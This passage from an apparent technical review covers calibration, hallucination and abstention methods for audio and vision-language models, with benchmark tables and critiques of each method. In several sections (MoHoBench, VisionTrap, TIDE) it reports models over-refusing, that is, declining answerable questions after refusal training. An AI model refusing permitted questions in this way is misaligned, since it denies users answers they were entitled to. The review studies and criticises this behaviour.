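where $P$ is the soft prompt, $\tilde m$ the recording (clean or altered) and $y_t$ the target. For clean recordings, moderate damage and misleading insertions, the target is the model's own answer to the clean recording, even if it was wrong. For complete silence and noise at −20 dB, the target is "CANNOT DETERMINE".

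The table compares results on MMAU for the original prompt, a hand-written instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and AnchorPrompt. The first two numeric columns show the share of questions the model still answered, and the last shows false abstentions on clean audio.

| Model | Prompt | Silence | −20 dB noise | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Original | 73.3% | 59.4% | 3.0% |
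| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Instruction | 47.8% | 38.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AnchorPrompt | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Original | 39.1% | 27.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Instruction | 40.2% | 28.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | AnchorPrompt | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Original | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Instruction | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | AnchorPrompt | 6.7% | 13.4% | 0.0% |

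AnchorPrompt taught all three models to abstain with almost no false abstentions, which the instruction failed to do. But silence and −20 dB noise were in the training data, so the models may have learned to recognise these two conditions rather than to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

The choice of target also does not depend on the question. At −10 dB, or with 80% of the recording silenced, the target is still the clean-audio answer. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues found that accuracy falls sharply at these levels, so for many questions the training probably rewards guessing. The published results cover 10 and 0 dB, 40% and 60% silence, and the two abstention conditions, but not the levels in between, where this problem would be easiest to detect.

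Under moderate noise, AnchorPrompt raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on SAKURA, a benchmark about animals, emotion, gender and language, from 58.8% to 68.6%. Accuracy on clean audio rose by almost as much, from 65.9% to 75.1%, partly because the model stopped declining questions it could answer. Noise lowered accuracy by about seven points both before and after training. Accuracy rose much more, from 27.4% to 73.2%, when the prompt included a wrong answer stated as fact, but the training had included such prompts.

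Mousavi and colleagues tested the soft prompt on two perturbations it had not been trained on: reordering the answer options and adding the reverberation of a large room. They measured consistency, or how often each model gave the same answer as it had to the unaltered question. AnchorPrompt improved consistency in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark for reordering, and in seven of nine for reverberation. Most of the gains were below five points, and Qwen2.5-Omni's consistency on MMAU with reverberation fell from 82.8% to 78.6%. Both perturbations leave most of the evidence in place, so the tests measure whether answers stay stable under new conditions. Testing whether models still abstain under new conditions would require a new way of removing the evidence, such as replacing the recording with an unrelated one.

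## Calibration: matching confidence to evidence

AnchorPrompt taught audio models to give either an answer or none at all. A model can also attach a confidence to its answer, such as "a toaster, 70%", so that the user can decide whether to rely on it. This helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence roughly matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. The confidence can be a number written in the answer or one implied by the model's token probabilities.

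### Expected calibration error

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into $K$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\big|,$$

where bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

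| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, so the confidence is off by 14 points on average.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table got 64 of the 100 questions right. If it had stated 64% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but users would have no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC would be 0.50 if the model always stated 64%. It is 0.58 for the confidences the model actually stated, which are less well calibrated but slightly better at separating right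 answers from wrong ones.

### Other uses of the word

Some papers on preference training use "calibration" for things that this measure doesn't capture. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, used it for adjusting a reward by how well a sentence matches the image. Their model writes several candidates for each sentence of a description and scores every candidate $s$:

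$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s).$$

$R_T$ is the probability the model assigned to the sentence, and $R_I$ is 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the sentence (or 0 if that is negative). DPO then trains the model to prefer the description with the highest total over the one with the lowest. For a 20-token sentence with a typical token probability of 0.8, $R_T$ is about 0.01, while $R_I$ can reach 100, so unless $\lambda$ is close to zero, the CLIP score almost entirely determines which description is preferred.

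After three rounds of preference training, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 48.8% to 21.0%. An existing self-rewarding method, in which the model judges its own answers without CLIP, reached 24.0%, so using CLIP to score image relevance may account for little of that gain. CLIP seems to matter more for the 13B model, where the share was 28.0% with it and 37.0% without. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether either model's confidence matched its accuracy.

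P²-DPO's "calibration loss" doesn't measure confidence either. A model could lower this loss by relying more on visual detail while becoming more overconfident.

### Stated confidence on corrupted images

A calibrated model should become less confident as damage to the image makes its answers less accurate. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested this on GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all long out of date. They applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five levels of severity and asked the models to state their confidence.

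On 36 everyday questions, accuracy fell slightly as the corruption became more severe, while confidence stayed fairly stable. All three models were overconfident on average at every severity level. On 29 harder questions about scenes in Japan, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose with severity under all three kinds of corruption. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After some noise was added to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

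The exact ECE values are unreliable with so few questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model that was 80% sure of each of 36 answers would have an average ECE of about 0.05 by chance. Borszukovszki and colleagues also excluded refusals, which shrank the sample further at the severe levels, where models refused more often. But the consistent overconfidence is hard to explain by chance, and newer models may also be overconfident. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Du and colleagues (2026) that the confidence of vision-language models is insensitive to image damage.

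### Semantic perturbation

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, train models to connect the two. Their method, CSP, starts with a question and an answer about an image. A small language model picks out the object they concern, and two vision tools outline it. Software then draws a target confidence $c$ between 0% and 100% and adds noise to the object alone, in a number of steps that depends on the target:

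$$T_c = T_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{c}{100}\right).$$

When the target confidence $c$ is 100%, the object stays clean, and when it is 20%, the object gets four fifths of the maximum number of noise steps. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to state $c$ when asked how certain it is of the answer. SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model, then trains it to prefer $c$ to $100 - c$, for example 80% to 20%.

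The model learns little from these pairs about the middle of the scale. At a target of 50%, the preferred and rejected responses are identical, so the pair has no effect. No pair compares 80% with 90%, although a difference of that size can determine whether a user should rely on an answer.

A larger problem is that the target confidence depends on the amount of noise, not on how often the model is right. Half the noise steps always give a target of 50%, even though the same noise in the earlier bus example hid the route number but left the shade of the bus obvious.

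CSP nevertheless lowered ECE in all 20 combinations of four models and five test sets, though in a few cases by less than 0.01. The table gives results on the adversarial questions, the hardest of POPE's three sets. The last two columns show how often the model gave the right answer more confidence than the wrong one.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Right answer ranked first, before | After |
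|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.548 | 0.441 | 27% | 61% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.477 | 0.395 | 4% | 72% |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.185 | 0.129 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.379 | 0.240 | 28% | 64% |

Random guessing between yes and no would rank the right answer first half the time, so Qwen2-VL's 4% suggests that it often gave both answers the same confidence or didn't use the scale as intended. Part of its improvement may come from learning how to use the scale. Even after training, its confidence was off by about 40 points on average.

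In the ablation on Qwen2-VL, fine-tuning alone helped moderately and SimPO alone hardly helped. Adding noise to the whole image instead of the object did not improve calibration. Zhao and colleagues conclude that uniform noise imitates visual uncertainty poorly. Uniform noise may also let the model judge the noise level from any part of the image, a cue that clean test images lack. Noise on the object forces the model to use the part of the image that the question is about. The main tests used POPE and AMBER without added noise, so they don't show whether confidence falls by the right amount when a new image is damaged.

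### Training on the model's own checks

In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use "self-calibration" to mean keeping the training data within what the model can perceive. They argue that detailed descriptions from a stronger model teach a weaker one to guess. After they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of its descriptions that contained a hallucination rose from 31.2% to 62.7% on the AMBER benchmark. Much of that rise probably comes from longer descriptions, since the share of named objects that were wrong rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%. If errors are independent, those figures imply that the model went from naming about five objects per image to about ten.

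Chen and colleagues' method, OSCAR, relies on the model being better at checking a claim than at writing a faithful description. For example, LLaVA might mention a clock that isn't in the image, then answer no when asked whether there is one. They asked LLaVA about every hallucinated object in 500 captions and deleted the objects for which it answered no. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 49.0% to 36.0%. But they asked only about absent objects, so a model that always answered no would have removed every error. The test doesn't show how often the model would also answer no about real objects.

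OSCAR builds descriptions sentence by sentence with a tree search, which explores several continuations and passes the score of each finished description back to its sentences. The model scores each sentence by the probability it assigns to the sentence mentioning no object absent from the image. It also scores the quality of a finished description, but only if every object named there is in the dataset's list for that image. DPO then trains the model on the best and worst branches, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

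After three rounds, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 49.0% to 27.6% for the 7B model and from 44.8% to 5.4% for the 13B model. Coverage on AMBER fell by three to four points. The self-check contributed little alone. After one round on the 7B model, the hallucination rate was 45.6% using search with the self-check, 44.0% with the object lists, and 32.0% with both. So the method depends on outside labels as well as the model's judgement, and those labels work much like CHAIR, which is also used to compute the test score. Nobody checked whether sentences that the model rated 80% likely to be faithful were faithful 80% of the time.

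### Uncertainty as a training weight

Some variants of DPO give more weight to words whose probability changes most when the image is removed or damaged. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, object that this reinforces what the model can already recognize. If a model fails to detect some ships in the background, the probability it assigns to the word "ships" in a preferred description hardly depends on the image. These variants then give the word little weight, although it is what the model needs to learn.

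Their method, UE-DPO, looks for such words with a different score. Let $a$ be the next token in the preferred answer and $\hat a$ the token that the model would choose given a noisy image. The score compares their logits $\ell$ under the clear image $m$:

$$u = \ell(\hat a \mid m) - \ell(a \mid m).$$

If the model would write "people" with the noisy image, and with the clear image it gives "people" a logit of 5 and "ships" a logit of 3, then the score is $u = 2$, and the model still favors its guess after seeing the clear image. Among the 40% of preferred tokens that respond least to the image, UE-DPO increases the weight of those with high scores, by up to 30% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In rejected answers, it reduces the penalty on tokens that depend on the image but still have high scores, because some of them may be correct.

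After training on 5,700 RLHF-V pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench of 60% with DPO and 48% with UE-DPO. On AMBER, 22.9% of its descriptions contained a hallucination with DPO and 17.4% with UE-DPO. Most of UE-DPO's benefit came from the extra weight on preferred answers. With 16,000 RLAIF-V pairs, its advantage almost disappeared. The rates were 38% with DPO and 37% with UE-DPO on MMHal-Bench, and 13.4% and 12.5%, respectively, on AMBER.

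These results support the new weighting more strongly than they support the criticism of the old one. V-DPO, a sensitivity-based method, scored 27.3% on AMBER with the same dataset. That is worse than even plain DPO in this experiment, so the training set-ups must differ in other ways. A direct test would compare weighting the sensitive tokens with weighting the neglected ones in otherwise identical runs, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

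OSCAR and UE-DPO also conflict on how to treat details that the model misses. OSCAR's premise is that training on them teaches the model to guess, while UE-DPO gives them extra weight. Which is right probably depends on where the detail was lost. If the image encoder captured the ships in a harbour scene but the language model didn't use that information, extra weight could help. If the ships are too small for the encoder to capture, the model can learn only that harbour scenes tend to contain ships. The score $u$ is high in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues' example includes distant people that the model may be unable to see, and they acknowledge this limit.

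### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Preference pairs show a model which answer is better, but not how likely that answer is to be right. *SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with reinforcement learning on two open models of about 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to state its confidence in the whole answer and in individual details. The model then answers each training question eight times, and an update favours the answers that earned more reward than the average of the eight.

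Besides accuracy, the reward includes a Brier penalty, $(c - a)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. For a model that is right 70% of the time, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average and stating 90% costs 0.25. Exaggeration and false modesty both cost reward.

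SAVOR also adds a bonus when the ECE of the eight responses is lower than that of the previous group. As printed, this bonus can't affect training, because all eight responses receive the same amount and subtracting the group's average reward cancels it. Ding and colleagues report that removing the bonus worsened calibration, so their code may apply it differently.

On POPE's adversarial questions, ECE was 0.085 with SAVOR and 0.272 with the same kind of reinforcement learning without the calibration reward. That is a large improvement, but the baseline looks strangely poor. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE can't exceed its error rate, so a baseline like that with an ECE of 0.272 would have got more than a quarter of these yes/no questions wrong. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much older model, gets about 15% wrong. The baseline was therefore either unusually inaccurate or often underconfident.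 Scores on two general benchmarks, MME and MMBench, stayed about the same after SAVOR training.

In use, when the model's confidence is below 50%, it zooms in on the region it attended to most and answers again. If its confidence is still below 50%, it abstains. During training, a question is labeled uncertain when most of the model's eight responses are wrong. A model that correctly guesses that a guitar it can't see has six strings would therefore learn to be confident, even though the image contains no evidence.

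### Whether confidence reflects the reasoning

*VL-Calibration* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, but has the model state its confidence in its perception and in its reasoning separately, to try to stop language priors from hiding visual uncertainty. Yang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way and measured an ECE of only 0.081. They then asked whether the model's stated confidence depended on what it had written beforehand.

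The model's stated confidence mostly didn't depend on the image description or answer it had written. In the 4-billion-parameter version, replacing the description with a different one left the distribution of stated confidence nearly identical in 82 to 90% of cases, up from about 40% before calibration training. Replacing the answer made almost no difference in 78 to 89% of cases, up from 58 to 72%. Hiding all the written reasoning from the model raised its confidence. Its confidence also did not systematically fall after it wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck".

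Some of this may be harmless, because the model still had the image and the question when its reasoning was hidden, and it could judge from those how hard the question was. But a confidence that stays the same when the answer changes can't be a judgement about that answer. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it succeeds on questions of each difficulty, without assessing the individual case.

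### Confidence and the cost of an error

Calibrated confidence lets a user decide when an answer is worth having. Suppose a right answer earns $g$ points, a wrong one costs $l$, and abstaining earns nothing. A model with a chance $p$ of being right should answer if $pg > (1-p)l$, which gives

$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

With +1 for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, the threshold is 80%. The overconfident model in the two-bin example would answer all 60 questions on which it stated 90%, gaining 42 points and losing 72. If it had stated its real accuracy of 70%, it would have abstained on all of them and lost nothing. SAVOR's threshold of 50% would suit a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

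Berman and Deng (2026), in *Good Memory Has ECC*, tested whether models follow this logic. The models received a long sequence of symbols as text or video and had to answer whether a short sequence had appeared in it. One prompt offered +3 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so even a coin flip would gain points on average. The other offered +1 and −4. The prompts also stated the confidence threshold for answering, 25% and 80% respectively. The table shows coverage, the share of questions that InternVL3.5 models answered, and their average score under the harsher rule, calculated from the published figures.

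| Model and input | Coverage, +3/−1 | Coverage, +1/−4 | Accuracy, +1/−4 | Average score, +1/−4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, text | 100% | 100% | 80.3% | 0.0 |
| 30B, text | 100% | 99.8% | 82.3% | +0.1 |
| 38B, text | 99.2% | 98.4% | 81.7% | +0.1 |
| 8B, video | 100% | 100% | 55.1% | −1.2 |
| 30B, video | 100% | 100% | 48.6% | −1.6 |

Answering every text question was barely justified, because accuracy was slightly above 80%. On video, the models were close to guessing and would have scored far better by abstaining on every question. Versions of InternVL3.5 that reason at length had lower coverage on text, between 34% and 65%, but their coverage also barely changed with the penalty. Berman and Deng also counted responses that ran out of space or ignored the required format as abstentions, so the lower coverage may not reflect caution.

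Other models responded only slightly more to the larger penalty for errors. The largest drop in the share of questions answered was for Qwen2.5-VL on short natural videos, from 67.0% to 60.8%. It had been getting most of the questions it stopped answering wrong. Under the milder rule, its accuracy had been 56 points higher on the questions it continued to answer than on those it later declined. The model therefore had some information about which answers were unreliable, but a much larger penalty made it act on that information in only a few more cases.

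## Abstention: declining when the evidence is missing

Developers can also train a model to decline when the input doesn't support an answer, instead of relying on it to act on its own confidence. But the model can learn to decline habitually, which prevents correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### Reasons for refusing

Suppose a user uploads a blank image and asks which medicine is in the bottle. The model might reply that the image is blank, that it can't give medical advice, or that it can't help. Only the first reply tells the user what went wrong. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) calls these evidence-based, safety-based and generic refusals. The study used a language model to classify each response as one of these refusals or as an attempted answer. The classifier separately flagged mixed responses, which both decline and answer, such as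 "The label isn't visible, but it is probably ibuprofen."

The reason a model gives for refusing is only weak evidence of what caused the refusal. Suresh and colleagues gave three open models 900 harmless questions that the images couldn't answer, with and without added instructions. Telling the models to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. InternVL3-2B's refusals also rose, from 13.9% to 27.1%, when an instruction to refuse only harmful requests came before the question, even though every question was harmless. Only 12 of its 900 responses gave a safety reason, while refusals citing missing evidence rose from 77 to 144 on the same images and questions.

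Moving the instruction about missing evidence from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points for both InternVL models and raised them by 15 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Four training methods on MoHoBench

The 900 questions come from a larger benchmark, *MoHoBench*. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) had models write questions about 2,334 images and kept 12,158 that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. Some, such as why elephants have gathered by the water, need context from outside the image. Others have a false premise, refer vaguely to "the thing", or ask for a subjective judgement. The 28 models they tested refused 21.3% of the questions on average.

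A refusal rate of 100% isn't clearly the right goal on this benchmark. About a third of the 900 questions are subjective or philosophical, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of living beings. A model could reasonably answer that question by describing what in the picture might have this effect.

Suresh and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 examples with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and three preference methods. The table shows refusal rates with no added instruction, with the share of mixed responses in brackets.

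| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (1.8%) | 26.6% (1.6%) | 34.7% (2.4%) |
| SFT | 87.7% (27.9%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 94.9% (17.7%) |
| DPO | 40.4% (2.1%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 88.7% (24.1%) |
| ORPO | 83.9% (33.2%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 94.2% (22.3%) |
| SimPO | 20.0% (2.8%) | 27.7% (1.7%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

SFT and ORPO, whose loss includes an SFT term, had large effects on all three models. Both directly raise the probability of the refusal, whereas DPO can lower its loss just by making the rejected answer less likely. This could explain why DPO had little effect on InternVL3-8B, but not why it had a large effect on Qwen2.5-VL. The instruction about missing evidence raised InternVL3-8B's refusal rate to 65.4% without any training, far more than DPO did.

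Training settings matter as well as the loss, so these results don't rank the losses in general. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SimPO, and the model refused 99.6% of their questions, compared with 38.9% in these results.

Mixed responses inflate the high refusal rates. After DPO, 798 of Qwen2.5-VL's responses counted as refusals and 217 were mixed. A mixed response can count as either a refusal or an attempted answer, so the number of clean refusals lies between 581 and 683. That is 65% to 76% of the total, still about twice the original rate.

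Many refusals also explained little. Zhu and colleagues had a model score the explanations from 1 to 10, with 3 or less for a refusal that gave none. For InternVL2.5-2B, the average fell from 6.5 to 3.6 after SFT and 4.3 after ORPO. After DPO it was 6.8, and the refusal rate was still 89.5%. By contrast, Suresh and colleagues' judge classed every refusal by the SFT version of Qwen2.5-VL as evidence-based. A stock sentence about insufficient information could explain both the low scores and this classification, since it gives a reason without identifying what is missing.

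### Testing for lost answers

Suresh and colleagues used two controls to check whether the trained models also refused questions they could answer. They asked each model to explain what was in 176 images, and none refused. They also tested the models on 650 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of academic questions, and accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points.

These controls are narrow, because almost any image can be described and academic questions don't resemble the ones used in training. A model that had learned to refuse every question beginning with "why" could pass both. A stronger control would pair the question "Why have the elephants gathered by the water?" with an image that shows them drinking.

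*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a refusal rate can be without answerable questions as a control. The researchers gave models examples of uncertain answers and a code for abstaining. LLaVA-7B abstained on 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, the best result of four models, but also on 97.2% of ordinary answerable ones.

In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) included both questions the model could answer and questions it couldn't in training and testing. The images are clear, but the model may lack the knowledge it needs, such as where a building is. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled it known if at least seven were right. For known questions, the preference pair ranks the correct answer above "I don't know". For the others, it ranks "I don't know" above the model's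 own wrong answer.

The table gives correct answers and correct abstentions as shares of all 3,000 test questions, 60% of which were known and 40% unknown.

| Training | 7B, correct answers | 7B, correct abstentions | 13B, correct answers | 13B, correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 49.9% | 4.3% |
| SFT | 34.4% | 32.7% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 50.2% | 6.7% |
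| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 20.4% |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SFT gained about 31 points of correct abstention but lost 11 points of correct answers. ORPO gained 12 points of correct abstention with no net loss of correct answers. DPO, which started from the fine-tuned model, undid most of the abstentions that SFT had taught. This may be partly because "I don't know" is the rejected answer in 60% of the preference pairs. If a model can't tell known questions from unknown ones, making that answer less likely on every question reduces the loss on most pairs.

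### Why ordinary training permits guessing

None of these methods trained on missing or wrong images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue that this omission is one reason models produce what Asadi and colleagues called mirages, descriptions of images they were never given. Ordinary training pairs every question with an image that answers it, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model would do with a blank image.

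The loss also gives little reason to use the image when the question almost determines the answer. Take the best model that ignores images and the best model that uses them. The difference in their average loss is the conditional mutual information between answer and image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignore}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{use}} = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, m) = I(y; m \mid x).$$

$H$ is the average uncertainty about the answer, measured here in nats. If 95% of the guitars in the training data have six strings and the rest have twelve, a model that always assigns 95% probability to six has an average loss of about 0.20. Counting the strings perfectly would lower the loss to zero, a reduction of only about 0.20. If the two kinds were equally common, counting perfectly would reduce the loss by 0.69.

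Ahmed and colleagues add that a model without an image answers as if it had seen the image most likely to accompany the question. That fits the mirages, but it is an assumption about how models generalise and doesn't follow from the loss.

### The two stages of TIDE

Their method, TIDE, is contrastive and supervised and uses no preference pairs. Its first stage is meant to make the image matter. In theory, it scores each candidate image by how much more probable it makes the correct answer than no image does, and trains the model to give the right image $m_0$ the highest score among $K$ candidates:

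$$A(m) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \varnothing)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{1} = -\log\frac{e^{A(m_0)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} e^{A(m_k)}}.$$

A model that ignores images gives all $K$ candidates the same score, so its loss is $\ln K$, or 1.61 for five candidates. The term for no image, $\varnothing$, is the same for every candidate and cancels, so this stage can't teach a model what to say about a blank image.

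In practice, the first stage compares vectors for the question and the images and doesn't use the answer. When Ahmed and colleagues trained with the loss above, mirages stayed near their original level. Their proof that the optimum excludes models that ignore the image therefore applies to a loss that didn't work well. The evidence for the version they use is experimental.

The second stage supplies the missing examples. Each question appears with its valid image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain (another X-ray, for example) and one from a different domain. The target is the answer $y$ for the valid image and a refusal $d_u$ for each of the other three:

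$$\mathcal{L}_{2} = -\tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m) + \sum_{u} \log \pi_\theta(d_u \mid x, u)\Big].$$

The training set has 3,000 questions and so 12,000 examples. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 held-out questions, averaged over four training runs. The first three rows show how often the model answered as if the image supported the question.

| Input | Before | After TIDE |
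|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Valid image (false abstentions) | 2.6% | 14.8% |

TIDE removed only about a third of the mirages when the X-ray showed the wrong body part. To reject such an image, a model has to compare it with what the question assumes, whereas it can recognise a blank image without reading the question.

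The figure for wrong images from the same domain is also the least certain. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to such images, compared with 13 of 140 for blank ones. Across 420 responses, the model judge agreed moderately with the final human labels (kappa 0.628). It found 96% of the mirages that people identified, but people labeled only 60% of the responses it flagged as mirages. The true mirage rates are therefore probably lower than reported, both before and after training.

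### Which examples taught the model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second stage alone with different sets of examples, and tested each version on 500 other questions.

| Training examples | Mirages, blank | Mirages, same domain | False abstentions | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 0% | 56.2% |
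| Valid and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Generic refusals, no wrong images | 91.2% | 72.0% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

Training only on valid images made mirages almost universal. The answer format may explain much of this, because a model that has learned to reply in one or two words has little room to say that the image is wrong. Telling the original model to answer directly was enough on its own to raise its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%.

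The generic-refusal control kept the same refusal sentence but paired it with unanswerable questions about valid images, and the model still answered most questions about blank images. The high refusal rates on MoHoBench may therefore not carry over to a failed upload, because Suresh and colleagues tested the trained models there only on unanswerable questions about intact images.

Whether TIDE lowers accuracy depends on the comparison. In the main test, average accuracy on valid images was slightly higher after TIDE (49.1%) than before (47.0%), but the second stage also teaches the model to answer this kind of question. In the smaller test, training on valid images alone gave 56.2%, and adding the refusals reduced it to 51.8%.

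False abstentions ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs and were most common in the runs with the fewest mirages. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in the models' thresholds for declining. In one run, lowering the score of the refusal's first token cut false abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%.

A separate image-text model can also reject mismatched inputs before the original model answers. With SigLIP in this role, the mirage rate was 6.0%, the same as TIDE's, and there were slightly fewer false abstentions (25.8% against 29.2%). But the combined system answered only 38.4% of valid questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for TIDE.

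TIDE also responded to gradual damage that its training didn't include. As valid images became blurrier, abstentions rose from 29.2% to 63.0%, and from 22.2% to 74.8% with the second stage alone. By contrast, the five models tested in MoHoBench, without this training, generally refused less when Zhu and colleagues added noise to the images. The blur result is encouraging, but there were no labels for which questions were still answerable from the blurred images. Some of the new abstentions may therefore be false, such as declining to say whether a blurred bus is light or dark.

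### What preference pairs could add

TIDE's examples convert easily into preference pairs. Let $d$ be the refusal, $y$ the correct answer, $\hat y$ the answer the model invents, and $\tilde m$ an image that doesn't support one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{abs}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(d \mid \tilde m) - \rho(\hat y \mid \tilde m)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y \mid m) - \rho(d \mid m)]\big).$$

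This is close to SymMPO's pairwise loss, but it has a refusal as the target, which the black images lacked. The first half penalises the answer the model actually invented, and the second penalises false abstention. Supervised training already does some of this, because raising the probability of the right response lowers the total probability of the others. Pairs would concentrate the training on the two responses the model is likely to confuse.

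The most useful pairs would probably use wrong images from the same domain, where TIDE left the most mirages. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* notes that a retrieved image may look similar without having a different answer, so its own pairs use slides with opposite verified findings. Pairs for abstention need a similar check that the second image does not support an answer.

Song and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since DPO on pairs in both directions preserved correct answers but left few abstentions. Adding an SFT term, as ORPO does, might help. Nobody seems to have compared supervised refusals with preference pairs on the same blank, mismatched and blurred images. Suresh and colleagues compared the losses on intact images, and Ahmed and colleagues used altered images without preference training.

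### Detecting a gap and still answering

A model may have the information it needs to abstain and still answer. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, built a benchmark, VAD-R, from unedited photographs. They removed questions whose wording revealed whether they were answerable, which left 1,852, half of them unanswerable. Eight open models given the 300 test questions abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable ones. When asked whether each question was answerable, they correctly identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones. For three commercial models, the figures were 16.3% and 94.9%.

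Part of that gap comes from a greater readiness to say no in the explicit test, where the open models also called 22.8% of the answerable questions unanswerable, and the commercial models 31.6%. Better evidence comes from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where He and Chen found a direction in the model's internal vectors that separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.92 when the model was judging them. The same direction reached 0.90 when the model was just answering. The information was therefore present while the model answered, though a probe can't show that the model would normally use it.

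The Rep2Act method makes the model write a decision token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before its reasoning and answer. A small classifier on the model's internal vectors contributes to the choice. One added loss widens the gap between the scores of the right and wrong decision tokens. Another makes the correct reasoning and answer more probable after the right token than after the wrong one, much as mDPO's conditional term compares one response under two images.

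Rep2Act raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's share of correct decisions to answer or abstain from 56.7% to 86.3%. Training with neither of the added losses gave 73.0%, and training with only one of them gave about 78%. On two other benchmarks, Rep2Act reached only 56.8% and 55.4%, a few points above the untrained model.

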